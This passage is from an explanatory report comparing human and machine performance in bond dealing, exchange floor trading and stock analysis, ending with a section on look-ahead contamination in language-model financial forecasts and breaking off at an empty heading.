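Here q is the chance that no dealer answers, s is the extra cost of the leak if that happens, a is the dealer's premium in a successful auction, and d is the dealer's markup by telephone. For a trade of $100,000 to $1 million, the rounded figures from the table are 0.08 for q, 9 basis points for a and 32 for d, so telephoning makes sense only if a failed auction would cost the customer at least an extra 265 basis points. For a trade of $5 million or more, q is 0.15, a is 3 and d is 6, and the threshold falls to 17 basis points. Customers seem to have worried about leaks, since they asked an average of 28 dealers about the smallest trades and 24 about the largest.

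A leak of 265 basis points is implausible, yet three-quarters of the trades between $100,000 and $1 million took place off the platform. Hendershott and Madhavan suggest that smaller or less active investors did not want to pay the cost of connecting to it. If so, telephone dealers kept much of this business because customers lacked access to the platform, rather than because the dealers performed better. The case that dealers performed better is stronger for the largest trades, where auctions did not clearly save money and the risk of a leak was greatest.

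About 30% of the auctions ended without a trade, and nobody recorded how many telephone searches failed. Hendershott and Madhavan say a full comparison would require randomly assigning orders to the two methods. Madhavan worked at the investment firm BlackRock, and MarketAxess supplied some of the data, although the results for the largest trades do not favor its platform.

The published paper concludes that these auctions work even for inactively traded bonds, and calls them a compromise between telephone search and an order book. This qualifies the Treasury study, in which dealers preferred the telephone to an order book when trading was thin but could not ask many others for a price at the same time. The auctions reduced the need for a broker to search, without having to reproduce the broker's knowledge.

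### How requests and baskets replaced telephone calls

At first, a request for quote mainly saved the customer time. A trader at the dealer still had to read the request, think of a price and type it in. Dealers then wrote programs to do this. The programs needed recent prices, which they could get because US dealers had begun reporting their corporate bond trades to a public system, TRACE, in 2002. Dealers who had once learned the going price by talking to customers could now get much of that information from the reported trades.

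By mid-2024, dealers traded about 30% of their US corporate bond volume without any human involvement, according to Coalition Greenwich figures in Cohen's *Lifting the veil*. The largest dealers had automated about 57% of their trading, and nonbank trading firms about 70%. Dealers were handling about 30,000 requests a day, which would take more than 60 people to answer by hand at one request a minute for eight hours.

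Portfolio trades also replaced calls, by bundling bonds that rarely trade with bonds that are easy to sell. Suppose an insurer wants to sell 150 bonds, 30 of which hardly ever trade. By telephone, its trader would have to look for a buyer for each of the 30. In a portfolio trade, the insurer sends the whole list to a few dealers, and each quotes one price for the entire basket. A dealer may accept the 30 because gains on some bonds in the basket will probably offset losses on others, and because it can resell the easy bonds quickly. The insurer can then sell the 30 before anyone has found buyers for them, although the dealer must still decide what to do with them.

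Coalition Greenwich (2026) reported that 78% of the corporate bond traders it surveyed at investment firms used portfolio trades, up from 73% a year earlier. Baskets of bonds that had taken a day or more to trade now took 30 minutes or less. In September 2025, portfolio trades made up 9.8% of trading in investment-grade bonds and 11.6% in high-yield bonds, which are issued by riskier companies, according to The DESK's *US credit issuance hit record highs in September*. By June 2026, they made up 13.8% of all US corporate bond trading.

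An electronic trade may still involve a person. In mid-2024, electronic trading already had close to half of the investment-grade market and almost a third of the high-yield market, but only about 30% of dealers' volume ran without human involvement. These percentages have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person at the dealer still set or approved many of the prices that customers received on a screen. The trading platform Trumid said that 88% of eligible requests went through without anyone touching them in September 2025, as The DESK's *Trumid's US electronic credit volume in sight of MarketAxess' and Tradeweb's* reported, but "eligible" probably excludes some of the most difficult requests.

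Someone on the customer's side usually decides when to trade, which dealers to ask and how much of the order to show. Hendershott and Madhavan's results suggest that these decisions matter, because asking too few dealers costs money by weakening competition, and asking too many may cost money by leaking information about the order. A customer who chooses well could add value even if programs send and answer the request, but no study described here measures how much.

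### How much of the telephone business is left

Much less corporate bond trading happens by telephone now than in 2013. Electronic trading accounted for 8% of the investment-grade market and 2% of the high-yield market that year, according to Cohen. In June 2026, electronic trading accounted for 53% of investment-grade volume and 34% of high-yield volume, according to The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June*.

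The electronic share of trading has grown unevenly. The investment-grade share was nearly flat from 2015 to 2017 and again in 2019 and 2020, but it rose quickly after each pause, so neither marked the limit of electronic trading. It was flat again in 2025, at just under 50%, while the high-yield share stayed at 32%, as The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* reported. By June 2026 the investment-grade share was rising again.

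Part of the shift may have come from the market becoming more active, as Barclay and colleagues expected. US corporate bond trading averaged more than $50 billion a day in 2025 for the first time, according to Coalition Greenwich. The share of US investment-grade bonds that went a whole week without a trade fell from 30% in 2016 to 10% in 2025, according to OECD figures in EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026). Fewer bonds now need somebody to spend days searching for a buyer or seller. The shift could also have increased trading, since people trade more when trading becomes easier.

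Large trades have been slower to move to electronic trading. In 2010 and 2011, only 3.6% of trades of $5 million or more took place on MarketAxess. By the end of 2025, about 35% of investment-grade trades of that size went by request for quote or portfolio trade, up from 7% a little less than a decade earlier, according to Barclays figures in Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026). People probably arranged a little less than the remaining two-thirds by telephone or chat, since some of those trades may have used other electronic methods. The 35% combines requests for quote with portfolio trades, so it doesn't show how often a program now prices a single large bond on its own.

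Most trading between dealers in older (off-the-run) Treasury notes and bonds still goes through voice brokers or platforms where people assist, according to *All-to-All Trading in the U.S. Treasury Market* (Chaboud, Correia Golay and colleagues, 2025). The dealers' choice is much the same as in the clearing records that Barclay and colleagues studied, which are more than 20 years old.

In 2022, however, dealers traded only about $40 billion a day of off-the-run Treasury notes and bonds among themselves and on the electronic interdealer platforms, compared with $79 billion a day with customers. Customers mainly trade these securities through requests for quotes, typically sent to four or five dealers. Across all Treasury securities, 68% of trading between dealers and their customers was electronic in October 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes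 surge*). That figure includes the newest notes, which are the easiest to trade.

Chaboud and colleagues give two reasons why order books have not taken over the older notes. The large order books accept only orders in round millions of dollars, and just a quarter of trades between dealers and customers are in such amounts. An order book also needs buyers and sellers in the same note at the same time. Some platforms now hold auctions at set times of day, but these often fail to find a match. Chaboud and colleagues think that a platform built for these notes might attract enough trading to support an order book. They do not compare the cost of voice and electronic trading in the older notes, so it is unclear whether brokers keep this work because they do it better or because dealers are used to finding each other through them.

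Electronic trading has replaced phone calls more than it has replaced dealers. Since 2012 MarketAxess has let investors answer each other's trade requests, which could in principle remove the need for dealers. By 2018 these open trades made up 12% of the corporate bond market, but trades directly between two investors made up only 2%, according to research that Chaboud and colleagues summarize. Most of the other open trades came from new firms that acted like dealers. Software could find a counterparty, but someone still had to own the bond until the next buyer came along. The same research found that even this small share of open trading increased competition and lowered costs.

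Loans to heavily indebted companies are at an earlier stage of the move to electronic trading. Banks and funds resell pieces of these loans to each other, and the contract terms can differ from loan to loan. Cohen, who works for the loan-trading platform Octaura, estimates that the electronic share rose from about 1% in early 2024 to about 6% in late 2025. Octaura alone claimed 7.7% of loan trading in January 2026. Both figures come from a company that sells electronic loan trading, but even by its numbers people still arrange more than nine-tenths of the business, partly because of long relationships between lenders and borrowers and the complexity of the contracts.

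Bond traders' jobs at investment firms have so far not disappeared along with the phone calls. Coalition Greenwich's 2026 survey found that these firms were adding a few traders, though they were increasing technology spending faster. High-yield desks averaged 2.2 traders, up from 2 a year earlier, according to The DESK's *US credit traders watch volumes, e-trading grow* (2026). Corporate bond trading had grown by more than 14% a year since 2022, so machines took on much of the extra work. The survey covers the customers' side of the market and does not count voice brokers, whose work the electronic systems replace most directly.

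## Do people on an exchange floor still improve prices?

Voice brokers survived in the least active Treasury notes, but people at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still work in some of the world's busiest stocks. The NYSE is the only US stock exchange with a trading floor. About 500 people worked on the floor in March 2020 (Flanagan, *Trading Loses 'Color'*, 2020). A few decades earlier, there were about 2,000 floor brokers alone (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, a podcast from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, estimates that people are involved in only 1% to 2% of trading volume across the US stock market.

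### Brokers, market makers and the closing auction

Floor brokers still carry out orders for investment funds and brokerage firms. Designated market makers, which succeeded the specialists, must quote prices to buy and sell their assigned stocks throughout the day, and programs do nearly all of this quoting. People step in mainly at the opening and closing auctions. If a stock has many more buyers than sellers, for example, the market maker can sell some of its own shares.

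The market maker also guarantees to fill every order that accepts the auction price, as NYSE (2020) explained in a guide to reopening its floor. When the exchange's computer runs the auction instead, the price can usually move no more than 10%, so some orders may go unfilled.

A floor with little trading during the day can still matter because of these auctions. Fund companies use the closing price to value trillions of dollars of investments, and index funds try to trade at exactly that price. On a normal day, the closing auction accounts for 5% to 8% of trading in NYSE-listed stocks, according to NYSE. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that closing auctions grew from about 4% of trading in S&P 500 stocks in 2011 to almost 11% in 2018.

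Floor brokers have a privilege in the closing auction called the discretionary order, or D Order. At the time of these studies, investors had to send ordinary closing orders to the NYSE by 3:50 p.m. and could not then change them. After 3:50, most traders could enter only orders that reduced an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Floor brokers could enter, change or cancel a customer's D Order until ten seconds before the 4:00 close, even if it made the imbalance larger. The exchange published running estimates of the closing price from 3:45 but left D Orders out of them until 3:55.

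Suppose a stock last traded at $50.00. Index funds have sent orders to buy one million shares in the closing auction at any price. Other investors have sent orders to sell 600,000 shares at any price, 100,000 at $50.02 or more, and 300,000 at $50.10 or more. Filling the index funds' orders takes all of these shares, so the stock would close at $50.10. At 3:56 a pension fund uses a D Order to offer 300,000 shares at $50.04. The expected closing price falls to $50.04, which would save the index funds six cents a share. But if the pension fund cancels at 3:59:45, the expected price goes back to $50.10, and hardly anyone has time to respond.

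D Orders made up about 35% of the NYSE's closing volume and could cost more than twice as much as ordinary closing orders. Hu and Murphy estimated that these orders earned the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in 2018.

### What happened when the floor closed

The NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. Earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had stopped all trading on the exchange, so nobody had been able to observe the market without the floor.

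*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor, before and after the closure. Spreads and pricing errors both rose in the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. Pricing errors, which measure how far trading prices stray from an estimate of a stock's underlying value, increased by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The effect on each trade is small, since an average error of 10 basis points would become 10.2 to 10.6. Most of the floor's benefit came at the open, at the close and early in the trading day.

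Roesch gave two possible reasons for the benefit. People on the floor pass on information that electronic trading can't, and clients can give brokers some freedom in how to carry out an order. The closure removed both at once, along with D Orders, but the floor reopened in two steps, which helped to separate these causes.

| | Floor brokers | D Orders | Market makers | Who ran the auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
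| March 23 | None | Unavailable | Worked remotely | Computers |
| May 26 | About 80, a quarter of the total | Available | Worked remotely | Computers |
| June 17 | Still limited | Available | About two dozen returned | Returning market makers, by hand if they chose |

The first step of the reopening brought back brokers and their D Orders. The second let brokers speak in person with some of the market makers, although the exchange still banned spoken bids. If the floor's value came only from D Orders, the second step should have made little difference. Brogaard and colleagues concluded from the two steps that talking in person helps transfer valuable information that algorithms lack. This information is much like the market color that bond dealers gave their voice brokers.

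The June reopening also let market makers run auctions by hand again, and it restored their guarantee to fill orders in stocks where the exchange's computer had been running the auction. Any improvement may have come partly from these changes, not only from conversation.

The exchange had a financial interest in showing that its floor was useful, and its own evidence was weaker. Its researchers found that spreads widened after the floor closed, but they compared the four weeks to March 20, when prices crashed, with the following weeks, when prices recovered. The comparison included no unaffected stocks, according to the Congressional Research Service's description, so it could not separate the effect of the closure from the effect of the change in the market.

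The exchange's loss of business is also hard to interpret. Its share of US stock trading fell from 15.4% on the Friday before the closure to 10.9% on the Monday, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). But that Friday was a quarterly expiry date for options and futures, when closing auctions are unusually large. Over the following weeks, trading also moved away from exchanges generally, partly because individual investors were buying more low-priced stocks.

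### The evidence against late closing orders

Hu and Murphy viewed the floor less favorably after studying the last minutes of the trading day. They used closing auction data for S&P 500 stocks from May 2011 to October 2018, again comparing the NYSE with Nasdaq. Shortly before 3:55, other traders learned far less about the coming auction on the NYSE than on Nasdaq.

| | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
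| Average gap between the estimated and final closing price | More than 105 basis points | About 10 basis points |
| Share of final auction volume already matched | 58% | 98% |
| Unmatched orders as a percentage of matched orders | 53% | 3% |

The gap between the estimated and final price on the NYSE fell by about 45 basis points at 3:55, when the exchange added D Orders to its estimates. In about one auction in six, adding them turned a surplus of buyers into a surplus of sellers, or the reverse. By the last five seconds, the average gap had fallen to 3.9 basis points.

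These figures show that the estimates were poor, but not that the final price was wrong. To test the final price, Hu and Murphy checked whether it held until the next morning. A stock that jumps in the closing auction because of news should on average keep the gain, but one that jumps because index funds had to buy will probably fall back. On average, 66% of the auction's move away from the last market price had reversed by the next opening on the NYSE, against 27% on Nasdaq.

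The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* links the stronger reversals to unusually large last-minute imbalances, especially in stocks where relatively high floor broker fees may discourage other traders from competing. The pension fund's cancellation in the example above could cause such an imbalance.

Other evidence makes the comparison less one-sided. *Closing auctions* (Jegadeesh and Wu, 2022) found that the NYSE's closing auction had more depth, so it could absorb larger orders for the same change in price. It also found that the temporary part of a price move took three to five days to disappear on both exchanges, so a reversal measured the next morning captures only part of the correction. NYSE prices might have been no less accurate at the close and corrected faster afterward.

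### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Brogaard and colleagues studied spreads and pricing errors, largely during the trading day. Hu and Murphy studied the closing auction, and their clearest results are about what outsiders could know beforehand. A floor could help customers trade at narrower spreads in the morning and still leave other investors badly informed at 3:54 p.m.

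Roesch said that auction quality worsened without the floor, while Hu and Murphy wrote that closing auctions generally improved. They disagree partly because they define quality differently. During the closure, 84% of closing volume on the NYSE had matched by 3:55, up from 56% before. The estimated closing price also became more accurate, by about 124 basis points relative to Nasdaq. Much of this change was nearly automatic, because without late orders most customers had to commit by 3:50, so the estimates included more of the final orders.

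Hu and Murphy's results for the final price look less favorable to a market without a floor. The gap between the closing price and the last trade before it widened by 4.0 basis points on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq, and narrowed by only 1.9 after the May reopening. In their 2020 draft, they found no significant change in overnight reversals. In the published version, they conclude that the closure supports a causal link between floor brokers' late orders and weaker closing prices, but in the draft the evidence from the closure was much clearer for the estimates than for the final price.

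The turmoil of March 2020 also complicates both studies. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect stock prices to swing, averaged 14 in January, 58 in March and 41 in April. Comparing NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks does not remove the effect of shocks that hit one group harder. Nasdaq lists more technology companies, which suffered less from broken supply chains, so spreads on NYSE stocks might have widened more even with a full trading floor.

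The reopenings are a better test than the closure because the market was steadier by then, with the VIX averaging 31 in both May and June. When the floor partly reopened on May 26, the share of closing volume matched by 3:55 fell back to about 55%, and the price estimates worsened by about 104 basis points relative to Nasdaq. The pandemic can't easily explain changes that appeared in March and reversed on reopening, so Hu and Murphy's finding about estimates is solid.

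The test of the final price is less clear. Hu and Murphy argued that because the price gap narrowed by only about half, the original increase may have had nothing to do with the floor. But only about a quarter of the brokers had returned, and the market makers still worked remotely for the first three weeks, so one would also expect a partial recovery if people on the floor did improve the price.

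Brogaard and colleagues' result depends more heavily on the Nasdaq stocks being a fair comparison, because market stress directly affects spreads and pricing errors. The two-step reopening makes their case stronger than the closure alone would, since company-specific shocks are unlikely to have followed the exchange's timetable. Their evidence is stronger for a small benefit from the floor than for an exact figure of 2% or 6%.

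### Stocks that moved to another room

Evidence from before the floor shrank also supports the idea that personal contact improves prices. In *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange*, Battalio, Ellul and Jennings (2005) studied 1,096 stocks that the exchange moved from one room of its floor to another between 1999 and 2002. Most moved because the exchange opened a new room or specialist firms merged, and none moved because of poor service. The specialist moved with the group of stocks, but the brokers usually did not follow, because many of them worked in a single room. About 36 brokers traded the average stock before its move, and fewer than two of them traded it afterwards.

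Before the Hybrid reform, the threat of worse treatment next time may have kept floor traders honest. That threat works only if the same people keep meeting, so the move weakened it while leaving the company and the specialist the same.

Battalio and colleagues matched each stock that moved with one that had not, using company size, share price, trading volume and volatility. Trading costs in the two groups were about equal well before the move. From five days before the move to 27 days after it, the moving stocks' effective spreads were about five basis points wider on average, or more than a cent a share, compared with an average spread of about seven cents. Trading costs returned to normal after about eight weeks.

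The increase was larger, at 7 to 11 basis points, in stocks where traders faced more risk from others with private information. The traders on the other side did not earn more from the wider spreads. They seem to have charged more because they lost more, or expected to lose more, to better-informed brokers.

The few brokers who moved with a stock got better prices than the newcomers. In the riskier stocks, their spreads were about 16 basis points narrower on the day of the move, after adjusting for the size of the trade and other differences. At the rate this advantage was shrinking, it would have disappeared after about 21 days. Trades between two brokers who had moved also tended to be cheaper than trades between one of them and a stranger. The specialist had no part in those trades, so a change in the specialist's behavior can't explain the lower costs.

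These results warrant caution. Brokers who followed a stock probably knew their stocks better than other brokers did, since half of them had traded at only one post position, compared with a tenth of the others. Nearly nine-tenths of the stocks moved within a single month in late 2000, so the study has fewer independent events than its size suggests. Costs also began to rise about seven weeks before the moves, which fits the theory only if brokers already knew about the moves. Still, all four of the largest moves produced a similar rise and fall in costs.

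The result is some of the more direct evidence that familiarity affects what customers pay. In this case, familiarity took weeks to rebuild. Moving a stock disrupted relationships but left the floor in place, so the study can't show what customers would have paid in a market with no floor. In early 1997, floor brokers handled 44% of the value of all buying and selling on the exchange, so there were far more relationships to disrupt than there are now.

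### Options and metals floors

Several US options exchanges also reopened their trading floors after closing them in 2020. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. One stock or index can have thousands of options with different strike prices and dates, and many of them rarely trade.

The floors mainly attract complex orders. A fund might want to buy 5,000 options at one strike price, sell 5,000 at another and hedge the remaining risk with futures, all for a single net price. An order book may hold only small offers for each part. On a floor, a broker can describe the whole package to a group of market makers, and one may take it because the parts offset each other. Fox Business' *Coronavirus-shuttered trading floors reopen, making complex transactions easier* reported that two options exchanges, BOX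 and NYSE Arca, had reopened their floors and that Cboe, which runs the main market for options on the S&P 500, planned to do the same.

Edward Tilly, then Cboe's chief executive, said in Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* that customers would decide when the floor should close, and that electronic trading would replace it once brokers provided no service. But customers' continued use of the floor isn't good evidence of a human edge, because they didn't have an equal choice. Cboe disabled several trading features when it went fully electronic and restored them with the floor, according to an interview in Global Trading. Customers who welcomed the floor back may have wanted the features as much as the people. Researchers also lack a comparison like the one between the NYSE and Nasdaq, because S&P 500 index options trade only on Cboe's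 exchanges.

Other exchanges kept only part of their floors. CME decided in 2021 not to reopen most of the pits it had closed the year before, but it kept the one for options on short-term interest rate futures. The London Metal Exchange reopened its floor, the Ring, in September 2021. Traders there still set the official midday prices for metals such as copper by open outcry, but the exchange moved closing prices to its electronic system. The Ring is also useful for swapping one delivery date for another, because London's metal contracts can have a different date for every business day over the next three months. CME's livestock customers adapted more easily to the 2015 pit closures because they could trade a small number of standard delivery months on a screen.

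These floors may have an advantage in pricing complex trades, like the one a bond dealer has in pricing a basket. But the exchange chooses which price to set on the floor, and a price the whole industry uses attracts orders even if people are no better at finding it.

### How much of the floor's business depends on skill?

Floor brokers' advantage in D Orders looks mainly like a protected position. Brokers have entered these orders electronically since August 2019, and the technology doesn't require a person on the floor. The exchange could let any investor enter a late order, but it limits D Orders to floor brokers and charges more for them.

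D Orders' quick return in 2020 supports this reading. They had averaged 32.9% of closing auction volume in January. With a quarter of the brokers back, they reached 19.1% on May 26 and 30% the next day, according to NYSE. If each order had needed a broker's personal attention, a quarter of the brokers would probably have struggled to handle almost the usual share. This suggests that customers mostly wanted the later deadline, but it doesn't prove that the brokers added nothing. Some customers may also have wanted advice, and the brokers who returned may have been the busiest ones.

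Floor brokers also have privileged information. During the period Hu and Murphy studied, brokers could see data on the closing orders from 2 p.m., updated every fifteen seconds, while other traders had to wait until 3:45. A broker who predicts the close well with this data may be skilled, but an algorithm with the same data might do just as well.

The market makers are in a different position because they have duties. In July 2015, separate technical faults stopped trading on two US exchanges while the others stayed open. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity fell when the NYSE's designated market makers were lost, but not when the other exchange's voluntary traders were. Programs do most of these firms' trading, so the difference probably comes more from the firms' duties and privileges than from human judgment. Hu and Murphy suggest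 that the floor's special access to the close may partly compensate market makers for quoting narrow spreads during the day. If so, the privilege could benefit investors even though it distorts the closing auction.

The remaining uses for human skill on the floor are exchanging information in person and judging unusual auctions. Brogaard and colleagues' results support the view that people add value there, because the market worked slightly better with people and machines than with machines alone. The results don't show that floor traders outperform the best electronic auction an exchange could design, since nobody tested that. They also don't show that the benefit is worth the cost of the floor, including the higher fees for D Orders.

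The NYSE could test whether floor brokers offer customers anything beyond a later deadline. It could keep the floor open but let every investor enter and cancel closing orders as late as brokers can, then see whether customers still pay brokers. CME's livestock pits lost orders when a similar privilege ended in 2014.

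## Can human analysts still judge companies better than machines?

Stock analysts are easier to test than floor brokers because they publish predictions that anyone can compare with what happened. Most of the analysts in the studies below work for brokerage firms. Each follows a group of companies, reads their reports, questions their managers, and publishes earnings-per-share forecasts, a 12-month target price for the shares, and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell.

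### How to score a forecast

Suppose an analyst sets a one-year target price of $50 for a share, and on the same day a program forecasts $44. If the share trades at $46 a year later, the program's forecast was closer, because it missed by $2 and the analyst's missed by $4. Researchers repeat this comparison for thousands of forecasts and count how often the program was closer. A program as accurate as the analysts would be closer half the time.

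The count of wins doesn't measure the size of the misses. A program could win 55% of its contests narrowly and lose the rest by huge margins, and investors who relied on it would be worse off. A careful study therefore also counts very large errors.

Target prices are a fairer test than earnings forecasts. Managers have some freedom in how they report earnings, and some use it to match what analysts expect, so a forecast can influence the number it predicts. Managers have much less control over the share price.

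### The AI analyst of 2001–2018

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a program they called an AI analyst and compared its forecasts with the target prices that human analysts issued between 2001 and 2018. The January 2022 draft, which describes the method in detail, covered about 820,000 forecasts.

Each time an analyst made a forecast, the program made its own from public information available before that day. It used the company's past share prices and earnings, its growth and profitability, conditions in its industry, and economic figures such as interest rates and the oil price. It also used scores for the tone of the company's regulatory filings, and the later version added news and social media. The researchers left out all analysts' forecasts so that the program could not copy them.

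The training period moved forward with the forecasts. To forecast prices in 2006, for example, the program learned from forecast dates in 2003 to 2005, comparing the information available on each date with the share price a year later. If the market had fallen in one of those years, the researchers extended the training period back to three years before the fall, so that the program learned from both good and bad times.

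The final forecast combined three methods. Two build many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, and the third is a neural network suited to sequential data. The choice of method mattered a great deal, since a simple linear model in the draft lost to the analysts about three-quarters of the time.

The table gives the later results, as summarized in Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) and a review by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

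| Contest | Winner | Share of forecasts won |
|---|---|---|
| AI analyst against human analysts | AI analyst | 54.5% |
| AI analyst against human analysts, after correcting their predictable bias | AI analyst | 53.5% |
| Human forecasts plus AI against human analysts | Combination | 57.8% |
| Human forecasts plus AI against the AI analyst alone | Combination | 54.8% |

The program's lead was modest, but trading on it would have been profitable. A portfolio that bought shares when the program's forecasts were more optimistic than the analysts', and bet against shares when the forecasts were less optimistic, would have earned 8% to 14% a year more than its risks explain. Few investors could have earned this at the time, because the researchers chose their methods years later, knowing which ones had worked.

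Human analysts beat the program more often when judging companies in financial distress and companies with many intangible assets, such as research, software and skilled staff, which accounts measure badly. They also did better with small companies, thinly traded shares and industries where competition was changing quickly. The program did better when there was plenty of public information, which the draft measured by counting the reports a company filed on important events.

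Judgment is one explanation for this pattern. A program learns from examples, and few companies come close to bankruptcy. Such a company's value may depend on whether its banks will extend a loan, which an analyst can think through without having seen a similar case. But some of the human advantage may have come from better information. Most of the draft's inputs were quarterly figures, so an analyst who revised a forecast the day after a rival's product launch knew something the program did not. Analysts at large brokerage firms also did better against the program, and those firms can pay for more research.

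The combination was also a program. The researchers added analysts' recent forecasts, and facts about the analysts, to the AI analyst's inputs and trained it again. The last row of the table therefore shows that analysts' forecasts contained something useful that the AI analyst lacked. It doesn't show that analysts would do as well if they received the AI analyst's forecast and made the final decision themselves.

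In the published study, combining the analysts' forecasts with the program's also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the program's. The draft called an error extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Some of this gain would come from combining any two forecasters who make different mistakes. If one expects a share price of $20 and the other $50, a forecast in between is unlikely to be the worst of the three.

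Human analysts gained ground on the AI analyst over time. To find out why, Cao and colleagues studied what happened when data companies began selling satellite images of store parking lots, which became available for different retailers at different dates. Once a retailer's images were available, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the AI analyst, mainly at brokerage firms that were hiring people with AI skills. The AI analyst did not receive the images, however, and might also have improved with them.

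### Analysts' predictable optimism

Analysts tend to be too optimistic. Their employers may want business from the companies they cover, and the analysts want managers to keep talking to them. In the 2022 draft, the median target price was about 8% too high.

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, in *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), measured bias in analysts' earnings forecasts. They trained a program to make the best forecast it could from the information available at the time, and counted the difference between its forecast and the analysts' as bias. Analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked. Companies with the most inflated forecasts later had lower stock returns. Their managers were also more likely to issue new shares, which suggests that some were taking advantage of a high price.

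A predictable bias is also a correctable one. Cao and colleagues trained a program to predict each analyst's next error from facts about the company and the analyst's record, and then subtracted it:

corrected forecast = analyst's forecast − predicted error.

An analyst who sets a target of $54 and usually overshoots by 8% would get a corrected target of $50. In the published study, correcting for predictable bias in this way raised the analysts' share of wins only from 45.5% to 46.5%. That was still 3.5 points short of even, so most of their disadvantage came from something else.

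Some firms sell stock recommendations produced mostly by software, with a little human help. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli compared these automated analysts with traditional ones in *Human Versus Machine* (2022). The automated analysts spread their recommendations more evenly between buy, hold and sell, and revised them more often. They relied less on earnings announcements and more on the long annual reports that people struggle to read in full. Their buy recommendations also seemed to earn investors more.

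Yet share prices reacted less to the automated recommendations than to the human ones. Investors may not have trusted the programs yet, or they may have valued human analysts for other services, such as introductions to managers. In either case, human analysts could keep their customers without making better recommendations.

### Turning words into numbers

Researchers first turned the soft information in annual reports into scores by counting words. They made lists of positive and negative financial words and calculated a report's net tone:

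net tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words.

A 5,000-word report with 60 positive words and 110 negative ones would score −0.01. This method misreads many sentences, such as "Our losses fell and the lawsuit ended without a penalty," which is good news but contains the negative words "losses," "lawsuit" and "penalty."

The AI analyst used word counts and a neural network that considered context. The network was meant to separate managers' comments on future performance from their remarks on other subjects, such as the weather. In the draft, text accounted for about a tenth of the inputs' total contribution, less than past earnings or the state of the industry.

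Large language models can read a whole passage and return a score directly. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on the section of a quarterly report in which managers explain the results. The sample had 45,964 reports from 2001 to 2024, and the median section was about 6,500 words long. Each model gave each company a score between −1 and 1. The study compared companies whose reports reached the market on the same day, to see whether those with higher scores had better stock returns that day.

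They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Word counts scored 0.019, or 0.026 when they used the change in tone since the previous quarter. The language model Qwen3-32B, reading the same kind of text, scored 0.071. That correlation is still weak, and it fell to 0.026 for returns on the following day, so investors would have had little time to use the model's reading.

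Machines can now also analyze earnings calls, in which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model that reads call transcripts and predicts, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the company will raise or cut its investment spending. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to rewrite chief executives' presentations, keeping the figures but changing the wording, to measure how much the wording alone sways analysts.

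### When a model has already seen the answer

Language models create a problem that mostly didn't affect the AI analyst, which Cao and colleagues retrained for each period using earlier years. A commercial language model is trained on a huge collection of text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If the cutoff is in 2025 and a researcher asks the model to forecast a company's 2023 earnings, it may already have learned the result. This is called look-ahead contamination, and it can make a model that remembers the result appear to be good at forecasting.

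OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates before its training cutoff but was much less accurate for later dates, according to research that *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) summarizes.

The effect on earnings forecasts can be large. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave a model from the GPT-5.6 family only a company's stock symbol and the dates, and asked whether the shares would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for later ones. In the same study, a trading program built on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff if it could see the company's name, but lost 25.5 after the cutoff.

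Researchers have several ways to limit the problem, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model to use only information from before a certain date | The model may still draw on what it has learned |
| Masking | Remove names and dates from the text | The model may recognize a company from other details, and it loses useful background knowledge |
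| Date-limited models | Train a model only on text from before the forecast date | Training is expensive, so these models are usually smaller |
| Tests after the cutoff | Use only events that happened after training ended | Few events are available, often from a single market period |
| Live forecasts | Collect forecasts before the outcome exists | Results take months or years |

*FutureX* (Zeng, 2025) tests models on live questions, so the answers cannot already be in their training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses an easier check. It gives a model only a date and asks whether a share rose or fell, then treats the model's confidence as a measure of what it may have memorized.

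Contamination affects some tasks more than others. One study summarized in *MemGuard-Alpha* used date-limited models and a much larger ordinary model to predict the next day's returns from news. Their risk-adjusted returns were similar, which suggests that memory gave the larger model little help. A model has probably read much more about a famous company's bad quarter than about how its shares moved on an ordinary day.

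### Recent models against professional analysts

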